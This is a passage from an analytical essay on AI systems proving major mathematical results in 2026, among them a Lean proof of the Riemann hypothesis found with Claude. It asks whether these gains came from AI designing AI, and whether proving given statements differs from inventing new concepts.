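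On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had compiled the code, used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and checked the proof with several separate programs.

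This last result is better evidence of a general rise in mathematical ability than the earlier ones, because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis before AI solved it. With only a handful of earlier successes, one could still suspect that AI was solving just those famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky points out that people had named the hypothesis more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

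### Where the gains came from

These results would confirm the explosion argument only if the mathematical ability came from systems designed by earlier systems. The published accounts point mainly to other causes.

Much of the Navier–Stokes result may reflect the number of AI agents used rather than the ability of each. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems in 88 hours* reports that the agents worked on it together. If all of them ran throughout, they spent 880,000 hours in total, or about a century of one agent's time. Klainerman puts the cost of the computing at many millions of dollars.

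The August results suggest the opposite. They came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that generating the text that led to all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at list prices. At roughly $200 a problem, the number of attempts cannot explain the results, and the model must have been very able. However, the estimate covers only the successes. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems and failed.

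A human expert contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. Alpöge had found a way to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he then guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, by his account, Claude "far outpaced" him. The work also drew on the output of a rival company's AI. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

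The companies have disclosed little about how they trained these systems. If they used verifiable rewards, as Ord describes, the gains in mathematics and programming had a common cause. A laboratory that buys more chips and writes more problems with automatic checks will improve both. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks between March and October, while its models advanced from an Erdős conjecture to a Millennium Prize Problem. We would expect this if mathematical ability depends on design ability, but also if both depend on the training budget.

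AI did have some part in making these models, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August. To know how much this contributed to the mathematics, we would need to know how good the same models would have been if people had done all the work. The accounts of the proofs don't include that comparison. The 2026 results therefore show that mathematical ability can rise steeply, but we can't tell from them whether it rose because machines had become better designers.

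### Whether mathematics helps to design AI

Mathematical ability might also improve the ability to design AI. If so, gains in each ability could lead to further gains in the other.

The theorems themselves are unlikely to have much practical effect. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and hundreds of papers and books have explored what would follow from it. An engineer can use those consequences without waiting for a proof.

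Mathematical skill is more promising. Williams suggests that solving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable, though he adds that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow. AlphaEvolve has already made training slightly faster by solving a mathematical problem, finding a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication. But much of AI research is deciding which experiments to run and working out why they went wrong, and skill at number theory may help little with that.

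Yudkowsky bases his warning on the training methods behind the proof, which he thinks should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. That is below weapons grade, but the same production line could perhaps enrich uranium further.

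This argument does not need mathematics to help with design, because one training method improves both. Its weak point is the word "definitely". A proof checker can determine exactly whether the whole task has been done. Some parts of AI design can be checked almost as exactly, such as speeding up a piece of code or training a small model to reach a given score, and the inference is convincing for those parts. But testing a large new model takes months of training and produces scores that may mislead. The method that produced the Riemann proof would therefore have far fewer attempts to learn from, and less reliable scores for each.

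### Proving statements and inventing concepts

All the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. Proving a given statement is a well-defined task, unlike finding the right question or concept. Klainerman argues that this search is the creative core of mathematics, and that success at proving given statements gives no reason to expect success at it.

His best example comes from algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's concepts transformed algebra. A machine that produced only Abel's proof would have settled the question without making the more important discovery.

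Klainerman also explains why machines might master proofs first. Within a fixed formal system, a program that tries every possible proof will eventually find one if it exists. AI makes this hopelessly slow search practical by suggesting where to look. One could add that an exhaustive search would also eventually produce every possible definition, including Galois's, but couldn't pick out the useful ones. Judging a definition takes an idea of what mathematics is for, while checking a proof is mechanical. Ord's difficulty about grading therefore arises even in mathematics, where grading seemed easiest.

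Klainerman cites the Navier–Stokes result itself as an example of a proof that brings little insight. It solves a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and he expects the solutions it constructs to be so contrived and unstable that we can learn little from them about real fluids. He would rather know whether solutions stay smooth for all but certain exceptional starting conditions, a question he thinks neither people nor AI can yet answer.

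Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm the field by pursuing famous problems as benchmarks.

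Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it may be years before any of them can explain why. Alpöge's attempts to write out the proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Klainerman reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, particularly because of its effect on young mathematicians. This is an objection to making the prediction in public and doesn't address whether it is true.

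Some evidence supports Tsimerman. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof contains a completely new construction. Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of surprising steps. In one, Claude proposed chaining a very large number of *theta lifts*, an established technique for moving between different kinds of mathematical object, and worked out how long the chain had to be. These accounts make it hard to argue that AI only repeats known arguments.

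But a new construction becomes a concept in Klainerman's sense only when people find that it organizes questions beyond the proof it was made for. The Riemann proof builds on an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, describes it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. This suggests an extraordinary command of existing ideas more than a new theory. In August, Brown himself said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. But mathematicians took decades to appreciate Galois's work, so a few months without a comparable success is weak evidence that machines cannot achieve one.

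Another reason for doubt, according to Klainerman, is that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that first produced a concept. AlphaZero weakens this argument because it surpassed human players without studying their games, let alone their thoughts. It could do so because the rules of chess determine who has won. To invent concepts, a machine would need a comparable signal of success more than a record of how people invented them.

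Proof length is a partial signal of good concepts, because they often make long proofs short and a computer can measure the length. Klainerman says he can think of no more important goal in his own work on black holes than a shorter, more conceptual version of a proof that now fills well over two thousand pages. Alpöge expects somebody to simplify the Riemann proof massively, perhaps very soon. If an AI system does it by introducing ideas that number theorists then use elsewhere, Klainerman's distinction will be much weaker. But a system could also shorten a proof with tricks that explain nothing, so mathematicians would still have to read the result.

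Tsimerman's forecast of a "few years" already looks cautious for proofs. Klainerman wrote in October that handing theorem proving over to AI entirely was still far from reality, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled the following month. Tsimerman's forecast for definitions and conjectures is still a guess, and nobody yet knows how to measure that ability.
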